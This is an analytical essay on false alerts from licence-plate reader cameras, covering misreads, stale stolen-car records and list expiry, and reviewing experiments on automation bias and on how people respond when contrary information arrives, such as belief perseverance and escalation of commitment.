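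Given the harms assumed for the hatchback, an officer needed to be about 96% sure before ordering someone out at gunpoint without waiting for the dispatcher. The Los Angeles figures fall both above and below that threshold. Even after comparing the plates, an officer can't justify such a stop from these data, but has good reason to follow the car and ask about the record.

The department's rule is looser than Roseville's, requiring Los Angeles officers only to "attempt" to verify an alert before a stop. 404 Media says they often do not, but the inspector general did not measure how often they tried.

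### Why the two errors need different checks

An officer can catch a misread by looking at the car, but not an out-of-date record, because that record matches the car in every detail. The driver's papers may show that the driver owns the car, which is strong evidence that the police have returned it. But the officer usually sees the papers only after stopping the car, and only the agency that entered the record can confirm whether it is still valid.

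The errors also differ in what a second alert is worth. Take 29% as the chance that the software read a plate correctly. Suppose a second camera photographs the same car from another angle, and its software gives the same string 95% of the time if the first reading was right and 5% of the time if it was wrong. If the second reading agrees with the first, the chance that both are right rises to about 89%. (The 95% and 5% are assumed.)

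A second reading helps confirm an alert only if it is independent of the first. Roseville's cameras flagged one man's car at least six times because they misread a 9 on his plate as an 8. Officials suspected his plate cover, but the alerts continued after he removed it. If the software repeats such a mistake 80% of the time, a second alert raises the chance that the reading is correct only from 29% to 33%. A person reading the plate is a better second source than another camera running the same software, because people seldom confuse the same characters for the same reasons.

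When a record is out of date, a second alert adds no evidence that the car is stolen, however good the camera. It only shows again that the plate is on the list, because the agency has not checked the record since the first alert. The Los Angeles officers who received more than eight alerts per plate still had only one unverified entry for each plate as evidence that the car was stolen.

Until someone deletes it, an out-of-date record also keeps producing alerts wherever a police force uses the list. A misread usually involves one car passing one camera, but the case of the man in Roseville shows that a plate resembling a listed one can keep triggering alerts for as long as the listed plate stays on the list.

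Vendors can reduce misreads. Flock offered to move some of Roseville's cameras and update the software, and Carscoops quotes a Flock product manager as "writing code as we speak". As plate reading improves, out-of-date records account for a larger share of the remaining false alerts. Suppose that 10% of Roseville's 416 correct matches, or about 42, were out of date. They would be only 4% of the false alerts in the audit. If the software stopped misreading plates, the share of alerts that were true would rise from 26% to 90%, and every remaining false alert would come from an out-of-date record. Officers would then have much better reason to trust an alert, but looking at the plate would no longer catch any of the errors.

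### How much of a list can be out of date?

Neither audit shows how long entries stay on a list after the police recover the cars, but an example with assumed numbers can show how the delay matters.

Let $S$ be the average number of days a car stays stolen, $C$ the average number of days between its recovery and the deletion of the entry, and $r$ how many times as often a recovered car passes a camera as a stolen one. Each entry is true for $S$ days and stale for $C$ days. If cars are stolen at a steady rate, then

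$$\text{stale share of entries} = \frac{C}{S+C}, \qquad \text{stale share of alerts} = \frac{r\,C}{S+r\,C}$$

If cars stay stolen for 10 days on average and agencies clear entries 1 day after recovery, then 1/11 of the entries, or about 9%, are stale at any moment. If recovered cars also pass cameras five times as often as stolen ones, because owners drive to work every day while a stolen car may sit in a garage, the stale share of alerts is 5/15, or a third. All of these alerts are correct matches, so checking the plate would not remove any of them.

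| Average time to clear an entry | Stale share of entries | Stale share of alerts if recovered cars pass cameras five times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1 day | 9% | 33% |
| 1 week | 41% | 78% |

The share of alerts that are stale can be much larger than the share of list entries that are stale. An agency that samples its entries and finds 91% of them correct may still be sending officers after the wrong people a third of the time. If thieves drive more than owners do, $r$ is below 1 and the effect is reversed. When $r$ is 5, another alert from a separate trip makes it somewhat more likely that the record is stale, because cars back with their owners are driven more than cars that are still stolen.

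An average delay of one day can also hide a few very long ones. If agencies clear 99 entries in just under 10 hours each and forget the hundredth for 60 days, the average is still one day, but the forgotten car's entry accounts for 60% of the total time that records are out of date. An officer with a stale alert may well be dealing with one of these forgotten entries, even at an agency that usually clears its records the same day.

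The one third in this example is close to the 32.3% that the press calculated for Los Angeles only by coincidence. The example covers every alert about a car that is or was stolen, while the press figure covers only the alerts that officers followed up and recorded in one of two ways. Nobody has published $S$, $C$ or $r$ for Los Angeles. Some of the 161 records may also have been wrong from the start rather than stale.

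The inspector general gives slow updating as an example of how a recovered car stays on a list, but does not count how often this happened. The police department gave the same explanation in its response, quoted by 404 Media, and blamed delays "outside of the Department's control", such as another police force or an owner being slow to clear a plate. That may be true of most of the 161, but no published figure shows how many were entered by other agencies and how many by the department's own unit, which is staffed around the clock to enter and remove cars its officers report stolen.

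To find out how long entries stay out of date, the department would have to log when police recover each car and when its entry disappears. The inspector general recommended new terms for vendors, yearly audits of who looks up the data, and a standard way to record stops that begin with an alert. The police commission unanimously adopted all of these recommendations, according to CBS News. The new records of stops should show how many drivers the police pull over in error, but not how long the entries behind those stops had been out of date.

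### What an expiry date can do

A list can also drop entries automatically after a set time. The Los Angeles police department's manual entries lapse after three days and Roseville's after 30, while the Los Angeles County sheriff's stay until someone removes them. An officer in Los Angeles can get alerts from both the police list and the sheriff's list. If two cars are entered on the same day, one on each list, and both are found that night, the police entry will lapse after three days, but the sheriff's entry can go on causing alerts for years if staff forget to remove it.

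Putting a three-day limit on every entry would be a mistake. Under the assumptions above, and if a stolen car has the same chance of turning up each day, about 74% of stolen cars would still be missing when their entries lapsed. The list would cover a stolen car for an average of only 2.6 days out of 10, but the stale share of entries would fall only from 9% to about 7%. Clearing entries within two hours of recovery would bring that share below 1% without reducing coverage. A three-day limit makes more sense for entries that officers type in because of something happening that week.

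Longer limits help with forgotten entries. In the example with one forgotten entry in a hundred, suppose the police recovered the car after 10 days. A 30-day limit would cut its stale period from 60 days to 20 and the average delay from 1 day to 0.6. However, about 5% of stolen cars would still be missing when their entries lapsed, and someone would have to renew those entries. Renewing them all automatically would be the same as having no limit, so the limit helps only if someone checks whether a car is still missing before renewing its entry.

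### Errors that are partly both

Some false alerts come from records that were wrong when they were entered, rather than from misreads or out-of-date records. Jalopnik describes a case in which the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department entered a missing plate incorrectly and marked it as stolen, although the owner had only reported it lost. Police in Minnesota then stopped a journalist in a borrowed car because of the entry. Clearing out-of-date records promptly would not have prevented the stop. Comparing the plate on the car with the one on the list would have been enough, but the officers did not do so.

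A warrant in Colorado is harder to check because it is real, but its subject is not the driver linked to it. The state's plates use both the letter O and the numeral zero. The police chief of Cherry Hills Village, near Denver, thinks someone entered the plate on the warrant both ways, and one version belongs to an unrelated driver.

Each of the usual checks can miss this. The camera reads the driver's plate correctly, and an officer who compares it with the list will see a match. If the officer then asks whether the warrant is still outstanding, it is. The officer would find the error by asking whether the warrant refers to this man or this vehicle. Comparing the driver's name and the vehicle with those on the warrant can partly answer that, provided that the entry includes them.

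Correcting the entry has also been difficult. The county sheriff's office and the state patrol each say that the warrant belongs to the other, and that only the other can correct the entry. The police chief has suppressed the alerts in Cherry Hills Village but cannot do so elsewhere, so officers in the next town will still get them.

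## Experiments on whether people check an alert before acting

The Minnesota officers who stopped a journalist over a wrongly entered plate could have caught the mistake by comparing two plates. A single case can't show how often officers fail to compare plates, because those who do rarely make the news. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same wrong alert, make the evidence against it easy to check, and count how many act on the alert anyway.

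### The first experiments

In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation failed to report some problems and gave false warnings of others, including an engine fire. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", which show flight information on computer screens, and could check the automation against other cues in the cockpit.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. When the researchers looked back over the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots check, or careful pilots may also tend to feel accountable.

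When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An officer who says after a wrongful stop that the car matched the description may therefore sincerely believe it without having checked, so a time-stamped record of a database query is better evidence of a check than the officer's account.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red, and pressed another when their plane passed a marker on a map. Half also had an aid that announced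 these events and told them what to do.

The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. On six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students only had to look at another part of the same screen to check. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

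On average, these students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Someone who thinks more than one instruction in six is wrong has good reason to glance at the gauge, but most of the time these students either did not look or did not act on what they saw. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check it.

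The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed about 41% of these, while students without it missed 3%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that such differences should raise concern about modern cockpit design. But across all 100 events in Skitka's report, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84. The aid made students worse at handling the events it got wrong but better at handling the rest. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Shutting down an engine by mistake may matter more than missing several markers on a map.

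### Not looking, and looking without seeing

The gauges were always in view, so the researchers could not tell whether a student who followed a wrong instruction had looked at them. Later experiments in Berlin avoided this problem by hiding the evidence until a participant asked for it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When something broke, an alarm came on and, for most participants, an aid offered a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The participant had to order the right repair. To check the diagnosis first, they could click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph to see its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. From these clicks, the software could record which readings each participant had opened before accepting the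 diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies with the same kind of task, in which 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of people who had opened them made the mistake. This suggests that most of the errors came from incomplete checking.

In the second of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues found signs of three reasons why some people still acted on the aid's wrong diagnosis. Some did not check all of the evidence. Others saw that the evidence contradicted the aid but decided to trust the aid anyway. A third group opened the right reading but did not take in what it showed, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing".

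The first two routes correspond to the weak and strong automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. Looking without seeing fits neither, because the person has consulted the evidence but isn't aware of what it shows. An officer with the characters from the screen already in mind might look at the real plate, read an 8 as a B, and honestly report a match. A log would record the check as made on time.

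Seeing an aid fail changes how much people check. In the earlier studies, participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, relied on it more. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

It is less clear whether an alert that tells people what to do is riskier than one that only reports a problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots, some with an automated aid, dealt with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong about where the ice was, pilots often followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and they did worse than pilots with no aid. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do. But in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, with 56 engineering students, automation bias appeared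 whether the aid only gave a diagnosis, also listed the actions to take, or offered to carry them out. The researchers had expected the bias to get worse as the aid did more.

### When the evidence is already on the screen

In an experiment with teachers in Greece, checking a grade took almost no work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise that someone had supposedly graded 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The fair grade was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI system had. Each teacher then graded the exercise.

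When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

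The grade supplied with the exercise was wrong by three points. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it were still off by 1.4 points when it was too harsh and 1.9 when it was too generous, even though they had a list that revealed the answer. Most of the failure therefore had nothing to do with AI. People gave too much weight to a grade that was already there, and the AI label made this somewhat worse in one of the two cases. The same could happen when a dispatcher passes on an alert without mentioning that it came from a camera.

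Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, stresses that younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper presents this finding more cautiously because the margins of error for some of these groups overlap. Its explanation for the main result is also uncertain. It attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent when it was harsh, but elsewhere reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both cases. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

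### How hard the check is

Checking an alert may take only a glance, or it may require knowledge that the person lacks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

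Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those that came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could not recognise without applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. These rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The 31% cannot be attributed simply to deference to AI, because nobody in the experiment did the task without a suggestion, and the rules were hard to apply. For one table, the suggested figure was correct, but verifying it required understanding a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of workers accepted it. If they had just been deferring to the AI, nearly all of them would have got this one right. Many of them probably checked the table but could not tell whether the figure was right.

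Beck and colleagues also varied the cost of disagreeing. Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. (In a model that took the workers' characteristics into account, accuracy was unchanged.)

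Requiring officers to fill in a form before dismissing an alert would therefore probably lead them to dismiss fewer alerts, whether true or false. That might help if nearly all alerts were true, but it would make things worse in Roseville, where 71% were misreads.

Workers who had told the researchers a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. They were more accurate overall partly because so many of the suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic's rejection rate is 10 percentage points higher than an enthusiast's for both wrong and correct suggestions. With four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, the sceptic catches 0.4 more errors on average and makes 0.3 more false rejections, a small net gain. With one wrong suggestion and 19 correct ones, the sceptic catches 0.1 more errors and makes 1.9 more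 false rejections. Scepticism is more useful the more often the system is wrong, so an organisation that wants its staff to be suitably sceptical has to tell them how often its alerts have been wrong.

Seeing the AI make mistakes at the start did not have this effect. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the workers and all correct for the other half, but both groups treated the next seven in much the same way. This seems to conflict with the Berlin studies, where a failure made people more careful. Feedback may explain the difference. In the life-support simulation, the warning light stays red after a wrong repair, so people find out that the aid was wrong. The online workers apparently had to notice the errors themselves, and those who accepted the first three wrong figures had no reason to become more careful.

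The time people spent was also a poor guide to whether they had checked well. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong. However, a separate analysis that controlled for other factors found that slower workers were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that automation bias has several causes. Besides too much trust, it depends on how demanding the output is to verify, how much the person knows about the task and about AI, and how complicated the system's explanations are. When checking is difficult, people trust the system more than they should, but when they put more effort into checking, they accept fewer wrong recommendations. These can both be true,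 because people may skip a difficult check instead of working harder at it.

Workload has a similar effect. According to earlier research summarised by Romeo and Conti, the bias also appears when people have only one task, so it depends on how much mental effort the work takes rather than on the number of tasks. This explanation only partly fits Skitka's students, who had several tasks at once. Those with the aid did not steer better than the others or find the work easier, so any attention they took away from the gauges had no visible benefit elsewhere.

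Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, add that overloaded people sometimes do the opposite and stop using the AI altogether. Nobody yet understands why some people respond one way and some the other. Under the same pressure, one police officer might stop every flagged car and another might ignore the alerts.

### Experts and time pressure

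Students and online workers may defer to an aid because they know little about the task. Studies of people doing their own jobs give mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche found that some studies report automation bias and others report little or none. They also found that results for experts differ even among studies with a similar set-up, in which the system makes one suggestion and the person accepts or rejects it.

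One of the weaker effects comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in the field, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task on the same images with an AI's answer on the screen. The AI was a real system, and its answers were far off on roughly half of the images. Participants could check an answer by zooming in on the image and judging for themselves.

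Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), a pathologist who had been correct alone switched to the wrong side, agreeing with the AI's wrong estimate. In another 29, the AI moved a pathologist from the wrong side to the correct one. The researchers write that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first estimates, whether or not the AI was right.

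This 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so it is not comparable with the 65% for Skitka's students, which is a share of the wrong instructions only. The rate among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right must be higher than 7%. But some of the 38 might have happened without any AI, because a person who puts an image at 27% one week may well put it at 23% two weeks later. Nobody in the experiment made the second estimate without the AI, so there is no way to tell how many.

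On average, the AI reduced the error in the experts' estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12, even though it moved more estimates to the wrong side of the 25% line than to the right one. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate a little less weight than their own. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that a number someone has seen pulls their own estimate towards it. But they also cite research in which giving independent advice about half the weight is reasonable. Doing so becomes a problem when the advice is bad, and in this experiment inaccurate suggestions still pulled the experts' estimates, though less strongly than accurate ones.

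The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. They gave the AI more weight under this limit, but it led them from right to wrong 19 out of 280 times both with the countdown and without it. Those errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 points instead of 19, which the researchers take as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe. With only 19 errors in each condition and a wide spread among them, this difference could easily be due to chance.

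Other research on time pressure is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. One possible reason is that people in a hurry use an aid only when reading its answer is faster than looking for themselves.

This evidence does not settle how a deadline affects someone who has to wait for a check. The pathologists had less time to study a picture already in front of them. An officer who has radioed the dispatcher has nothing to study during the six minutes before the answer comes, and the difficulty is holding off on acting until then.

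More experienced pathologists relied on the AI somewhat less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), the pathologists' reliance averaged about 0.5. In the model that Rosbach and colleagues fitted, reliance was 0.18 lower among those with over 15 years of experience than among those with under five, although only two of the 28 pathologists had under five. Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews found less over-reliance among experienced users but did not find that experience removed it.

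Expertise probably helps most when it gives someone a second source of evidence. A pathologist can look at the tissue and form an opinion without the AI. An experienced patrol officer may be better at spotting a misread plate, but has no second source to show that a record is out of date.

### Mistakes that cost nothing

The error rates in these experiments came from people who had little to lose by being wrong.

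| Experiment | How often the aid or suggestion was wrong | What a mistake cost the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 6% of instructions | Nothing (students took part for course credit) |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the 7 scored suggestions | For half of the workers, a lower chance of a 75p bonus |
| Goulas and colleagues | Always | Nothing (a charity received €0.50 per completed survey) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Far off on about half of the images | Nothing (the experts were volunteers) |

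In the model from the theory section, the threshold for acting without a check depends on the harm of acting on a false alert. If that harm is zero, so is the threshold, and a participant who never checks is behaving sensibly. Some of the people who made commission errors in the laboratory may have judged, correctly, that checking was not worth the trouble. They might behave differently if acting on a false alert would frighten a real driver.

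Beck and colleagues offered some workers a 75p bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and the offer made no difference to their accuracy. An average worker could expect only about 7.5p from it, on top of £1.95 for the task, so the result is weak evidence of what people do when a mistake could get them fired or injure someone. The researchers also suggest that the workers may already have been trying their best.

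Real work also differs in ways that could make people check less. A nurse or an officer may get dozens of alerts in a shift, be tired, and have colleagues waiting. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI's grade or judge more independently. The laboratory rates could therefore be too high or too low for real alerts, and we have no sound way to convert the 65% rate for wrong instructions on a student's screen into a rate for officers in patrol cars.

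The differences between conditions in each experiment are more likely to apply outside it than the rates are. Researchers assigned the AI label, the countdown and the extra typing at random or gave everyone both versions, so the differences do not depend on which participants were careful. But a difference found among people with nothing at stake could shrink or grow when people have something to lose.

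The experiments also measure whether people check an alert, but rarely when they check it. Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, Beck and colleagues' workers typically spent less than a minute on a table, and the teachers gave one grade. In each case, the action ended once the person pressed a button or typed a number. No participant had to continue an action, such as keeping someone in handcuffs or withholding a payment, while waiting for the result of a check. Most of these designs would record an officer who checks after five minutes the same way as one who checks after an hour, because both acted before checking.

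The wrong alerts in these studies also resemble misread plates more than stale records, because participants could see something that contradicted the alert, such as a gauge in the normal range or a list of correct answers. The closest parallel to a stale record is the emissions figures that were in the table but broke a rule about what to count. Workers caught fewer than a third of those.

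## Experiments on how people respond when contrary information arrives

In the experiments above, participants could use the evidence against a wrong alert from the start. The officer with the hatchback, by contrast, has already acted on the alert when the dispatcher radios back, and must now decide whether to stop acting on it.

No published experiment seems to have had people start acting on an automated alert, given them contrary information at a known moment, and timed how long they took to stop. One may exist, since research on alerts is scattered across many fields. The evidence on how long people take to stop therefore comes from related experiments, which seem to disagree. In some, people hold on to a belief or plan after the evidence has turned against it, while in others they abandon a machine's advice soon after seeing it make a mistake.

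### Pilots who fly on into bad weather

Flight simulator experiments have come closest to measuring how long people keep acting on a plan after contrary information arrives. In 2002, Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare had pilots fly a simulated cross-country trip under visual flight rules, which require pilots to see where they are going. The weather then became too bad to fly under those rules, early in the trip for some pilots and later for others. The researchers recorded how long and how far each pilot flew on before diverting. Safety researchers use the term "plan continuation" for carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to make it a bad one.

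Wiegmann and colleagues found that pilots who met bad weather early in a trip flew on for longer than those who met it late, and also thought the weather was better. If pilots flew on because they didn't want to waste the effort they had already put in, those who met the weather late should have been the most reluctant to turn back. More experienced pilots diverted sooner. The researchers concluded that pilots flew on at least partly because they misjudged the conditions.

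This result applies only partly to alerts. The pilots were following their own plan, and weather worsens gradually, so there was no single moment when they learned the plan was bad. A dispatcher's message that the owner has the car back is much harder to misjudge. The result applies better to cases where the evidence against an alert builds up in small pieces, none of which seems decisive.

### Officers told to expect a gun

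Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested how police officers respond when what they see contradicts an earlier warning. As the university describes it in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), more than 300 serving officers, armed with laser guns, listened to a recorded call about a possible trespasser and then faced a video of the man quickly pulling a mobile phone from his pocket. Of the officers who had heard only the original call, 28% shot him, compared with 62% of those who had also heard an update that he "appeared to be holding a gun" and 6% of those who had heard that he seemed to be talking on a phone.

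A human dispatcher gave the update, but a dispatcher relaying an automated gun alert might use almost the same words. In the experiment, one wrong sentence more than doubled the rate at which trained officers shot an unarmed man. Each officer had only a moment to shoot or hold fire, so the experiment did not measure how long officers keep acting on a warning.

Taylor attributes the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* similarly argues that suggesting a specific disease to doctors may direct what they look for. But some difference between Taylor's groups would be reasonable even without bias, because an officer who has heard that a man has a gun has more reason to think that a half-seen object is a gun.

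*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) uses a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for shooting or for not shooting. The model separates two possible effects of a warning. The warning could start the officer closer to the threshold for shooting, so that less evidence is needed, or it could change how the officer reads the evidence, so that reaching for a wallet looks more like reaching for a gun.

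Extra time should help more with a head start than with misreading the evidence. Johnson and colleagues report from earlier work that people who have longer to respond require more evidence before deciding, and a head start matters less when more evidence is required. If the officer is misreading the evidence, gathering more of it may not help. Nobody knows which effect was at work in Taylor's experiment, because Johnson and colleagues gave participants prior information about a person's race, not about weapons.

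### Beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

Psychologists have also found that people can keep a belief after learning that its basis was false, an effect called belief perseverance. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, then told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The researchers later explained to the participants that these results had been decided in advance. Even so, people who had received good results continued to rate their performance and ability more highly than people who had received bad ones. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, kept similar impressions of the participants.

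The made-up results contained no information about anyone's ability, so people who learned they were made up should have gone back to what they had thought before. One explanation for any remaining difference is that people had found reasons for their results, such as being a good judge of character, and still believed those reasons after learning that the results were meaningless.

Something similar could happen after a false alert. An officer who has taken a driver's shaking hands as a sign of guilt may still find the driver suspicious after the dispatcher says the car is no longer stolen. This is a guess, because the 1975 experiments measured people's opinions of themselves and others, and nobody had to stop doing anything. The experiments did suggest a partial remedy, because most people corrected their mistaken views of their own ability when the researchers also explained belief perseverance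 to them.

In the closely related continued influence effect, information keeps affecting people's reasoning after a retraction. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) cites Johnson and Seifert's 1994 work, in which people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They read early on that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) describes a more recent version, about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. Readers first learn that a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water, and then that there was no evidence against it, but they still think the company should take responsibility.

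Two meta-analyses disagree about how much information continues to influence people after it has been corrected. Chan and colleagues (2017) found a large remaining influence, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two analyses drew on different sets of studies, but their estimates are too far apart to predict reliably how strongly a retracted alert would continue to affect people.

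Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim several times or when the correction came after a delay, and better when they came from the source of the original claim. An officer in Los Angeles might get eight alerts about a plate before learning that the record is out of date, and that repetition could make the correction less effective. Hit confirmation has an advantage because the correction comes from the agency that made the entry.

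Some of this continued influence may also be reasonable. A statement that there is no evidence against a company does not prove its innocence, so a reader may still suspect the first report was right. The same doubt is harder to justify when the agency that listed a car as stolen says it has returned the car.

An alert about a person is more like an accusation than a story about a fire, and there is weaker evidence that accusations keep influencing people after being retracted. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments in which one piece of false information made readers think much worse of someone. After a retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment and none was detected in the other two. The combined result was also inconclusive. People may therefore be able to largely disregard a retracted accusation, at least when they are reading at their own pace and have done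 nothing to the person they suspected.

Bringing in a second person may help. Chen, Zhong and Li (2024), in *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, found that retracted information consistently had less influence on people who took turns while working together. With free discussion, the benefit depended on when the researchers tested recall. It is unknown whether two officers at the roadside would benefit similarly.

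An automated system can also influence people after it has stopped giving advice. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified 60 images of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes, and then classified 25 more on their own. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was gone, even though the task was easy to do without it. Warning participants about AI errors reduced this effect. But in an experiment that included a group who never had the AI's help, participants who had its help still made more mistakes than that group, even when warned. Nobody retracted the AI's advice in these experiments, so they don't test how people respond to a correction. They suggest that switching off a faulty alert system may not immediately undo what its users have learned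 from it.

### When the person who must stop is the one who started

Someone who started an action may also have a personal reason to continue it. In 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive giving research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen it. All then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions.

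The students who had chosen a division and seen it do badly gave it an average of about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the division between $8 million and $10 million. This is escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for starting it. A simple preference for the division they had picked can't explain the result, because students whose chosen division did well gave it much less.

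This suggests, but doesn't show, that an officer who ordered a driver out of a car at gunpoint might be slower to release the driver than a colleague who arrived later. Extra money can rescue a struggling division, but holding a driver for longer can't make a car stolen, so the officer has a weaker excuse for continuing. The officer can also see the person being harmed.

Staw's experiment varied whether people had made the original decision, while the simulator study varied how much of the trip pilots had completed. All the pilots were responsible for their own flights, and those who had flown further were not more reluctant to divert. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because having made the original decision may matter more than the time already spent on it. For alerts, that would mean people could be as vulnerable to escalation in the first few minutes of a stop as in the second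 hour.

Not every reluctance to stop is escalation, however, because the threshold for continuing a stop is lower than the threshold for starting one.

### Giving up on a machine that makes mistakes

Research on forecasting suggests that people stop relying on a model too readily. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to rely on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human, with a bonus for accuracy. People who had first seen the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

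Some researchers now design experiments so that one odd mistake by an AI does not make participants stop trusting it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), for example, participants got advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and the instructions warned them that it could miss images that looked easy to a person.

Studies that follow people's trust from one piece of advice to the next also find that it falls faster than it rises. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle had 75 adults look at 150 pictures and then complete 40 memory tests. In each test, participants tried to pick the picture they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was right and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A wrong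 recommendation lowered trust by more than a correct one raised it. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result from Lee and Moray (1992), whose participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and lost a lot of trust both times a pump failed.

This asymmetry is not necessarily a bias. Suppose someone thinks an aid's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 70%, and so expects it to be right 80% of the time. One mistake should lower that expectation to 75%, while one success should raise it only to about 81%. Mistakes are rarer than successes, so a mistake is stronger evidence of how accurate the aid is.

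Trust fell more after a wrong recommendation if the participant went on to give the wrong answer. This is harder to justify, because the aid had made the same mistake either way. If police officers react similarly, a false alert that ends in a quick apology will lower their trust in the system less than one that ends in a lawsuit. Most false alerts probably end quietly, so officers may learn too little from them.

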